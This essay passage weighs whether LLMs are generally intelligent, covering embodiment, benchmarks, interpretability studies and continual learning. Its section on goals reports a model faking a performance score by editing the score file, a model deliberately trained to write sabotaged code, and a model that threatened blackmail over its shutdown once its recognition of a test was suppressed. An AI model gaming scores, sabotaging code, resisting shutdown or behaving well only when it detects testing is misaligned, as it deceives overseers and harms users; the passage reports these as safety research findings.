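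In another version of the objection, which doesn't depend on definitions, Conner argues that bodies matter because a generally intelligent system has to adapt to feedback from its surroundings. LLM agents can now do some of this without a body. For example, GPT-6 Astra adapted to feedback in the ARC-AGI-3 games, though only in a simple simulated world and without any change to its weights.

The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* appeals to child development instead. Infants learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and abstract reasoning later builds on these experiences. This is good evidence about how people come to reason, but it doesn't show that reasoning can't develop another way. To show that, critics would need to find a kind of reasoning that LLMs fail at because they lack a body.

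One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) proposed a test that asks models for a picture of a possum with its body parts labelled. Models drew the possum well but might label a foot "ear". Another commenter blamed the way developers had added image systems to language models, and expected models to pass the test within one to three years. If better engineering fixes the labels, the errors were not evidence about bodies.

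### How high is the bar?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that a generally intelligent system can make mistakes, but they disagree about which mistakes are excusable. Chen and colleagues excuse hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs confidently make, because people also have false memories and biases. Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that LLMs can make completely different types of mistakes from people. Another commenter there pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly which questions she is likely to get wrong, while an LLM's errors are unpredictable. The comparison with human error is fair only if models can also predict roughly where they will fail.

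A contributor to Leiter Reports thought it was too lenient to excuse LLMs from universal mastery just because no person has it, since LLMs have access to far more data, memory and energy than any person. The contributor compared the argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, matching its path to a bird's and announcing "we achieved flight". This objection is good if intelligence means efficiency, as it does for Chollet, but weaker if the question is what the system can do.

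Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue more broadly in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI. They say the term originally meant "robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments and tasks", citing both Legg and Hutter and Hendrycks and colleagues. The criticism has some merit, because GPT-5 fell far short of the Hendrycks definition, and a system that can't remember last week's work does not comfortably meet the standard of "almost all cognitive tasks" either.

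Relying on Legg and Hutter conflicts with another of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' objections, though, which is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Their example is pigeons that learned to pick out photographs of people, including photographs they had never seen, without showing any flexible reasoning beyond that task. Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the rewards an agent earns, so a giant lookup table that earned the same rewards as a thinking agent would get the same score. The objection therefore applies to Legg and Hutter just as much as to Chen.

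According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that industry leaders have raised the standard for general intelligence with profit in mind, by demanding perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries. The term's meaning has probably drifted in both directions. *Turing cycles* adds that "AGI" brings to mind Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, and that Chen and colleagues slip into using it when they have argued only for general intelligence.

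### Do the test results generalise?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also deny that high scores show general ability. Tests isolate narrow skills, and developers increasingly train on the tests or on similar material. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that the available benchmarks don't cover everything general intelligence needs. This warning is right, but several of the examples in the reply to Chen are now outdated.

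- **Novelty.** They say that flexibility remains elusive in current systems. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is direct evidence against this.
- **Open mathematical problems.** LLMs had solved some of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismiss these results as quick recombination of existing techniques, sometimes on obscure questions. In early 2026 that was fair. A paper quoted on Leiter Reports admitted that the right expert could easily have solved the problems that its own system had solved. An offhand remark from 1981 already contained the answer to one of them. But Pachocki has since credited a newer OpenAI model with groundbreaking results on open problems. If mathematicians agree, the dismissal no longer covers the best models, and even the tier of revolutionary discovery may come within reach.
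- **The economy.** They cite studies from 2023 on how few workplace tasks AI could perform reliably, which predate every model discussed here except GPT-4. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, and it depends on costs and on how firms use AI as well as on ability.

Their evidence about *how* models reach answers has held up better. In one 2025 study, medical models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that answers correctly without the information it should need must be relying on something else. In another experiment, people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. When the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings.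 Researchers should repeat both studies on current models, but higher test scores alone wouldn't refute their findings.

Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, says LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges because they learn from written opinions, which often leave out the judges' real reasons. One reader replied that this sounds like ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, but the example also shows that a model that performs like an expert on an exam may not perform like one on the job.

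When a person passes a well-constructed law exam, others reasonably assume that she can do much else that lawyers do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig noted in 2023 that this assumption is riskier for a language model, because developers often tune models to the exam itself. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng describes how extensive such tuning can be. To improve a model in one programming language or one area of medicine, a developer may have to find or generate large amounts of text on that subject, then clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks.

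For example, suppose a job has 1,000 tasks and a developer has prepared data for 300 of them. The model succeeds 95% of the time on those and 50% of the time on the rest. It would score 95% on a test drawn from the prepared tasks, but its success rate on the whole job would be 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5%. A human expert's score would usually be less misleading, since people who are good at some tasks tend to be good at related ones.

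If developers eventually prepared data for nearly every task, the system would still be broadly competent. Ng's argument therefore does little to refute the claim that LLMs can do many things, but it gives strong reason to doubt that they can do whatever nobody has tested. He accepts that LLMs generalize to some degree, but far less than people do from much less text and practice. The *Nature* argument would be more convincing if it relied less on exams and mainly on tests like ARC-AGI-3, whose tasks nobody could have prepared for one by one.

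### The engineering version

A more practical claim is the scaling claim from the first section, with reinforcement learning, tools and memory as the known additions. It doesn't require current models to be generally intelligent already. In early 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI might arrive as early as 2026. Fortune (2025) noted that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware. This is a reason to examine the arguments for the predictions and not just who makes them.

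The argument relies mostly on the falling pretraining loss and the gains from reinforcement learning and better harnesses that the first section described. None of these trends has visibly stopped, but we can't tell from them whether further progress of the same kind will produce a missing ability, such as lasting memory.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also argue from theory that a neural network, given examples of inputs and outputs, can learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute. This guarantees very little in practice, because it sets no limit on how much data or computing power the learning would take. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues instead that AGI is impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that AGI's builders would need to model. That seems to assume that builders need such a model, but LLM developers had no adequate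 mathematical model of a human writer and still produced machines that can write.

Many researchers were sceptical in 2025. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) says that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened 24 experienced researchers to study 17 topics. AAAI also surveyed 475 people, 67% of them academics. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Over 60% thought that approaching human-like reasoning would require a system at least half symbolic, or based on explicit symbols and rules. In AAAI's published results (2025), 75% also agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back AI research.

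The 76% is weaker evidence against the engineering claim than it looks. The question was about scaling up current approaches, so someone who expected scale plus a new kind of memory to succeed could still have answered "unlikely". The field had no agreed definition of AGI, so respondents may have been rejecting different things. They also answered by spring 2025, before nearly all the results in this section. Astra's compact notes on ARC-AGI-3 are a small sign that a neural network can invent useful symbols without a separate symbolic component.

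The panel's list of gaps is more useful than the percentage. It included long-term planning, causal reasoning, interaction with the real world, continual learning and a structured memory of past events. Models have clearly become better at planning, at least in games. Hassabis still lists continual learning and memory as gaps.

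## Are current models merely statistical tools?

People who call an LLM "just a statistical tool" may be making several claims. "Statistical" can describe how developers train the model, how it computes its answers, or where its content comes from. "Tool" means the model has no goals of its own and does nothing until someone uses it.

Pretraining is statistical, but its loss depends only on the network's predictions, not on how the network makes them. A network that predicts entries in a multiplication table could have memorised the table or learned to multiply, and its loss on that table would be the same. Researchers can tell the difference only by testing the network on new numbers or examining its internal computations. Most of what a language model knows does come from people, but so does most of what a student knows, and we can't infer from the source how either uses that knowledge.

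### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Form is anything observable, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, the things that speakers use expressions to get across. Understanding is recovering the intent from the expression. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window, and no window appears in the text. A learner that sees only expressions therefore has too little information to work out the pairs.

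Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is a thought experiment in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages by underwater telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and never sees the islands, but it learns to predict how one speaker replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It manages small talk, but then the remaining speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it can only send back something that has worked before, like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

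The argument combines a claim about what text can teach with a prediction about behaviour. Because people constantly have new things to say, Bender and Koller expect that a system that doesn't understand meaning would need infinitely many memorised replies to keep up, much like the lookup table. This prediction has held up badly, since current LLMs write working programs to specifications that nobody has written before, a fair equivalent of the catapult task.

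The claim about text has held up better, but it covers fewer systems than it used to. Bender and Koller apply it only to systems trained purely to predict strings. In another example, they imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, a large code-sharing site, but never seen a program run. They say it would be unfair to ask this model for a program's output, because its training data don't show what programs do. They concede that some of the code contains tests pairing inputs with outputs, which could give a suitably equipped learner "partial grounding". RLVR, which rewards a model when its code passes tests, provides much more of this grounding. Many models also train on captioned images, which can connect a word like "coconut" to what it refers to. By Bender and Koller's standard, a current LLM could therefore have learned a good part of what Java means and something about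 what "coconut" means.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the harms of language models, including environmental damage, bias and text for which nobody is accountable. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms usually combine, without reference to meaning, and calls this a stochastic parrot. The paper argues that readers find the output coherent because people automatically look for a speaker's intention behind words, and that the output isn't grounded in "any model of the world". It infers this last point from the training data, but the point is a claim about how the model works, so researchers can check it.

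Good evidence supported their view at the time. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Bender and Koller report that other researchers then added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave the answer away. BERT's score fell to chance. Losing those clues would have mattered much less if BERT had been following the arguments.

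### A board inside a network

Researchers who look inside a network often begin with a *probe*, a small program that they train to guess a fact from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers edit the numbers and see whether the output changes as predicted.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players trap and flip each other's discs on an 8×8 board. Each of the 60 possible moves was a token, and the network had to predict a legal next move. The researchers did not give it the rules or any description of the board. Othello has far too many possible games for the network to memorise them all.

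Probes could still read the contents of the squares from the network's internal numbers. When Li and colleagues edited those numbers to flip a disc, the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. If it had learned only which moves tend to follow which, the probes would have found no board, and the edits would not have changed its predictions in an orderly way.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that a simpler probe could recover the board state if it classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the test to several other language models and again found a representation of the board.

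These experiments refuted the claim that learning to predict sequences can never produce a representation of whatever generated them. They don't establish to what extent LLMs form such representations, since the subject matter of LLMs is far messier than a board game with 64 squares and a few fixed rules.

### Unspoken steps and planned rhymes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. A single unit in such a network usually has many unrelated roles, which makes it hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. It was made of 30 million "features" that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the resulting explanation by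 suppressing or adding features in the original model.

The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it could have reached by going from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital, or by memorising that Dallas goes with Austin. When they traced the computation, they found features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised association between Dallas and Austin would not have produced. They also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two steps, so the model was using memorised association as well.

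The experiments on rhyme are more surprising because Anthropic's researchers say they had expected the model to write poetry word by word without much forethought. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When the researchers edited the features at the line break to favor a different final word in 25 other poems, the model wrote a line ending in that word 70% of the time. If the model had not planned ahead, nothing at the line break would have represented the last word, and editing there would not have redirected the line.

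Lindsey and colleagues also asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts shared most of the features for smallness and oppositeness, while separate features selected the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the "small" features with "hot" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable opposite of "hot" in all three languages. This counts against the idea that a model only combines word forms, since the three words for "small" have no form in common. Bender and Koller could reply, as they did about earlier networks, that a representation of how words resemble one another is only a weak reflection of meaning. The experiment does not connect the features to actual small things.

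The researchers acknowledge that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they found planned words in only about half of the poems. Because they published the successes, the results show that these mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

### Words that the model doesn't write

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic measured this more systematically in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later on. To find them, they calculated

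J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_layer(t)

Here h_layer(t) is the list of internal numbers at some layer and position t, and h_final(t′) is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_layer(t) would shift h_final(t′). The average covers 1,000 sample texts, which separates a general readiness to use a word from the effects of one particular text. Combining J with the model's own output step turns any internal state into a ranked list of words. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens because such a table of derivatives is called a Jacobian.

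In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs there are on "the animal that spins webs", and it answered "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, the model answered "6". As the paper explains, this edit would have changed nothing if the words shown by the lens only recorded the model's processing without affecting it.

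Across 50 such questions, the swap made the predicted new answer the model's first choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers also found that edits to the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the network than edits to the number, so the model was probably using the animal to find the number. If the "spider" pattern had included some "8", so that swapping animals swapped answers directly, both kinds of edit should have worked at the same depth.

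Many tasks didn't depend on these words at all. The researchers gave the model short passages and exchanged the pattern for the passage's language with that of another. With a Spanish passage and an exchange of "Spanish" for "French", the results were:

| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
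| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

A single edit correctly changed four different answers, so the model had not stored a separate association for every question. But the edit did not make it continue the passage in French, so not all its processing used the shared representation behind those answers. The model seems to have two kinds of processing, and it can continue text, the task it was mostly pretrained on, without the shared representation.

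Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten strongest lens patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores for summarising, translating and writing sonnets dropped well below those of the intact Haiku 4.5. But the model did about as well as before at classifying the mood of a text, finding answers in a passage and answering MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. This is another reason not to infer general intelligence from exam results, because a model can apparently keep its score on such an exam after losing most of its ability to combine two facts silently.

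The lens can directly find only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it misses a good deal. In a broader test of countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange worked in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. A failed exchange could mean that the model computes in some other way or that the lens found the wrong pattern.

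Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside checks are valuable. Neel Nanda, who leads related research at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues compare the results with the human brain, where a small amount of information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory of the brain, find many parallels but point out that the model has no body and no enduring memory of events.

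### Right answers without the right theory

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing why it moved. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation gave the reason:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, the distance r between them, and a constant, G. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. The same law also covers tides and falling apples, and you could not learn that from a list of planetary positions.

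*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. Its method, the inductive bias probe, repeatedly trains the network on small new datasets consistent with a proposed theory and examines how it extrapolates from them, without inspecting the network's internals. If the network has learned Newton's mechanics, its extrapolations should follow them.

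The network predicted orbits accurately, but it failed this test. When the researchers trained it further to predict forces, the formula that best described its answers did not resemble Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. If the network had learned the law, the same inverse-square formula should have appeared in every sample.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. When a network adapted to draw the board got it wrong, the incorrect board often allowed the same next moves as the real one. This qualifies the earlier Othello result, because the network seems to carry over to a new task mainly the part of the board that it needed for predicting moves. The orbit network may have done the same, since it could extend an ellipse from past positions without learning about forces. Training on prediction seems to produce as much of a world model as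 the predictions need. Human writing covers so many subjects that predicting it well may need a much more complete world model than predicting orbits does, but the experiments have not measured this.

Arithmetic is a clearer case of a model succeeding without the standard method. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several routes at once to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is around 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition in writing, but they found no sign that it had used this method.

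*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar "bag of heuristics" in several LLMs. Individual units respond to simple patterns, such as a result that falls in a certain range or has certain digits, and together they account for most of the correct answers. This lies between the school method, which should have shown up as a step that carries digits from one column to the next, and memorisation, which should have shown up as stored answers to particular problems. Partial rules like these can work well on numbers of familiar length but fail on longer ones, where the school method would still work.

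Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses these incomplete rules to add when the text contains no plus sign. The unit group for "6 plus 9" was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. Replacing the group with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998.

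In less exact subjects too, models can reach the same verdicts as people by different methods. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru et al., PNAS, 2025) compared six LLMs with expert ratings of news outlets and with ordinary people. The models and the ordinary people followed the same procedure, in which they chose criteria, gathered content from the outlet and justified a rating. The models' verdicts largely agreed with the experts', but the models relied on different criteria from the human participants and tended to mistake the way a text was written for evidence of its reliability. This difference in criteria suggests that the models were not judging as people do.

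This study provides less evidence about mechanism than the arithmetic research. It compares the criteria that models and people select and give as reasons, but a model's explanation may have little to do with its computation, as Claude's false account of carrying the 1 shows. People also misreport their reasons. To find out what determines a model's rating, researchers would need to edit the model's internal representation of, say, an outlet's writing style and see whether the rating changes.

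The word "statistical" therefore describes some of what LLMs do much better than the rest. The spider experiment would be hard to explain if models only repeated combinations of words, while the addition experiment suggests that they haven't learned the general method. Both kinds of mechanism can exist in one model, sometimes on the same question, as with Dallas. The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that LLMs are merely statistical tools.

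### Does a tool have goals?

In their *Nature* Comment, Chen and colleagues accept that LLMs don't form independent goals or act unprompted, but they don't think intelligence requires autonomy. They imagine the Oracle of Delphi as a system that answers accurately but only when asked, and they think it would still be intelligent. In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from "only a tool" that a model can't be intelligent. It won't persuade Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author, who thinks intelligence requires a goal. Legg and Hutter's definition falls between these positions, because their agent has to pursue rewards but the environment determines what earns them.

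A critic could object that people's cognitive tasks include noticing a problem nobody has raised and deciding what to work on. But the oracle could presumably identify what deserves attention if someone asked. It would lack only the habit of starting unprompted, which a few lines of software could add by prompting a model every morning to list what needs doing and passing the answer to an agent. Software can't as easily give the model a reason to care about one outcome over another.

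Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without developing plans of their own. They offer "normal technology" as a description of present AI, a forecast about future AI, and a recommendation that people keep control of it. None of these requires that models merely reproduce statistical patterns in text. A system could have an excellent world model and still work under human direction. If the description stopped being true, the recommendation would become more urgent.

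In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which agents acted outside their instructions while working on a task. Such departures would suggest that an agent has goals if they systematically helped it reach some outcome. Loss of control alone doesn't show this, because a car whose brakes fail is also out of its driver's control, but it doesn't look for another route to the destination.

Anthropic reports that when someone asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score in a pre-release test, the model edited the file containing the score instead of improving the system. The Jacobian lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

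The user had assigned the goal of a higher score, though surely not by this means, so the model didn't need a purpose of its own to behave this way. But a system can have a goal in a more modest sense if it represents an outcome and chooses steps according to whether they lead there. The rhyming model does this within a single line, since changing the planned word makes it write different words to reach the new ending. Locking the score file would be a useful experiment. If the agent found another way to fake the score, it would be pursuing a higher score, but if it went back to improving the system, it might only have misread the request.

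When people pursue a goal that someone else assigned, we usually consider the goal theirs too. An employee who falsifies sales figures to meet her manager's target has made the target her own, at least for the moment. She also has longer-lasting reasons, such as keeping her job, which explain why she would cheat on other targets too. The comparison with a model is only as strong as the evidence for something similar in its weights.

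Training can give a model a disposition that its users never asked for. Anthropic's researchers applied the lens to a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary programming requests, even when the output looked unremarkable, the lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" as the response began. It showed no such words in an unmodified model. No user had asked for sabotage, so the disposition didn't come from the request. Because it was trained in on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training creates such dispositions by accident.

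Another Anthropic experiment shows why it is hard to verify that a model will stay under human direction. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and similar words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, so a developer who relied on the original result would have overestimated how well the model would behave in a real office.

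## Can current models go on learning after training?

Continual learning is the ability researchers most often say LLMs lack. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis listed it as a gap, along with memory and consistent reasoning. In October, he estimated that AGI was two to three years away. According to Tom's Guide, he had said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away.

Part of Demis Hassabis's growing confidence comes from agents that carry out tasks with many steps, but that progress is different from learning after training. In January he said that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). In February he described models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (Observer, 2026, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*). He defines AGI as a system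 with all the cognitive capabilities that people have (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*), so his estimate for AGI depends partly on someone solving continual learning by about 2029.

The gaps on his list overlap. His example of inconsistency is a system that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but gets elementary maths wrong when someone words the question a certain way. People make silly mistakes too, but they usually remember being corrected, whereas a model with frozen weights can make the same mistake in every new conversation.

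### Three places to keep a correction

Suppose an LLM agent drafts a sales offer on Monday, and a worker tells it that prices for Norwegian customers should leave out sales tax. On Friday, another worker asks it to draft an offer for a firm in Bergen. The agent could have kept the correction in its input, in a file, or in its weights.

If Friday's request arrives in the same conversation, the correction may still be in the *input*, where the model can find it through attention. This works well for short tasks because nothing else has to happen. But attention compares each new token with every earlier one, as Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) explain in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. If the conversation has grown from 5,000 tokens to 500,000 by Friday, attention makes a hundred times as many comparisons per token. And if the second worker opens a new conversation, the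 model no longer has access to the correction.

The harness can instead save a *note*. Memory features in commercial assistants such as ChatGPT mostly work this way. On Monday the agent has to judge that the correction is worth saving and phrase it broadly enough, since "no tax on this offer" would be useless later. On Friday the harness has to find the note. A keyword search might miss a note containing the word "Norwegian", because the request mentions only Bergen.

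Changing the *weights* would remove the need to look anything up, and the agent might also apply the lesson in situations that no note describes. But one set of weights usually serves many customers, so the developer would have to keep separate additions for each firm, or the Norwegian rule would affect firms it doesn't apply to. If the worker was wrong, removing the lesson is harder than deleting a line from a file. The safety tests done before release would also have been run on a slightly different model.

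*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts files and weights into one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the system retains outside them, e is new experience and U is the learning procedure. If the weights are frozen, θ′ equals θ and only s changes. *Continual Learning Exam* counts a change to either θ or s as continual learning if it is meant to improve later work while preserving earlier abilities. By that definition, an agent that keeps good notes already learns continually, but Hassabis evidently wants more than that.

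### Why new lessons damage old ones

A model with only two weights is enough to show why updating weights is hard. It estimates delivery times as

days = a + b × overseas

where "overseas" is 1 for foreign orders and 0 for domestic ones. Both weights start at zero, and the model first trains on foreign orders, which take six days. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 3. The model then trains on domestic orders, which take five days. Only a affects these estimates, so training raises a to 5 and leaves b at 3. The model now gets domestic orders right but predicts eight days for foreign ones.

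Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. The model could have fit every order with a = 5 and b = 1. But the loss on domestic orders doesn't depend on b, so training on those orders alone can't find these values. Training could find them if some foreign orders were mixed back in. This is called replay, and it takes a lot of compute when the old data run to trillions of tokens.

Language models have the same problem. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) taught a model new facts, then tested it on other general-knowledge questions and on school mathematics. Ordinary further training caused catastrophic forgetting on both. So did LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, because the added weights still affect the model's output on unrelated questions.

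The researchers had more success when they used memory layers, which contain many slots, and updated only a small selection of the slots. The model learned more of the new facts and forgot much less. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to existing pretrained models. One of its methods scores each slot by how much more the new text uses it than other text does. The models again forgot little, whereas ordinary further training made them much worse at school mathematics. In the delivery example, this would amount to giving domestic orders their own weight.

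### Losing the ability to learn

A network might gradually become worse at learning new tasks, even if it never needs the old ones again. This is called *loss of plasticity*. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired up 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures, showing it each one 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new pictures from the same two categories.

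The tasks stayed equally difficult over time, and nobody retested the network on old ones. Falling scores therefore meant the network was learning less well, not forgetting old tasks. It got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

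Dohare and colleagues found the same pattern with many network designs and training settings. In another experiment, a network was trained on 100 categories of pictures, with five added at a time and the old ones kept in the training data. At first, its earlier training helped it beat networks trained from scratch. This advantage disappeared after 40 categories, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

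The most dramatic failure occurred in a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by RL. It improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed. It was trained with a standard RL algorithm that developers have also used to train language models on human preferences. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar decline in agents that cycled through a series of Atari games.

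Dormant units account for part of the problem. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its weighted inputs add up to less than zero. If that happens on every example, gradient descent can't adjust the unit's incoming weights, and the unit stays dormant. Dohare and colleagues found that many units became dormant and that others became too similar to one another. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, by Prakash, He and colleagues, describes the result in terms of the loss function: most of its useful curvature is gone by the time a new task begins, so gradient descent has little to guide it.

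Random starting weights make the units of a new network different from one another. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps supplying a little of that variety. Backpropagation is the standard way of calculating how each weight should change. The algorithm performs an ordinary update and then, in each layer, does the following:

1. It rates every unit. The new rating is 0.99 × the old rating + 0.01 × the size of the unit's output × the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1 would contribute 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 before the multiplication by 0.01.
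2. It exempts units that are too new to judge. On the ImageNet tasks, the grace period was 100 updates.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the remaining units to a running count. With 512 units and a fraction of 1 in 100,000, the count reaches 1 after about 200 updates.
4. When the count passes 1, it picks the unit with the lowest rating, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. It then subtracts 1 from the count.

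The reset unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output until training changes them. It also starts with a rating of zero, so without the grace period the algorithm would immediately reset it again.

With this addition, the network kept its ability to learn on ImageNet, and the loss in the 100-category experiment disappeared. The robot, which also had a small penalty on large weights, kept improving for all 50 million steps. On ImageNet, such a penalty alone was often enough. Loss of plasticity therefore comes from the usual training methods, not from neural networks as such.

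It is unclear how much this matters for LLMs. Dohare and colleagues didn't test any, because a systematic study would have cost too much. In their experiments with scrambled pictures of handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, and they say a network may lose none over a few tasks. The algorithm may also need changes for other kinds of network. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), a robotics study, used units whose output levels off at a maximum, and changed the rating to favour units that still had room to change.

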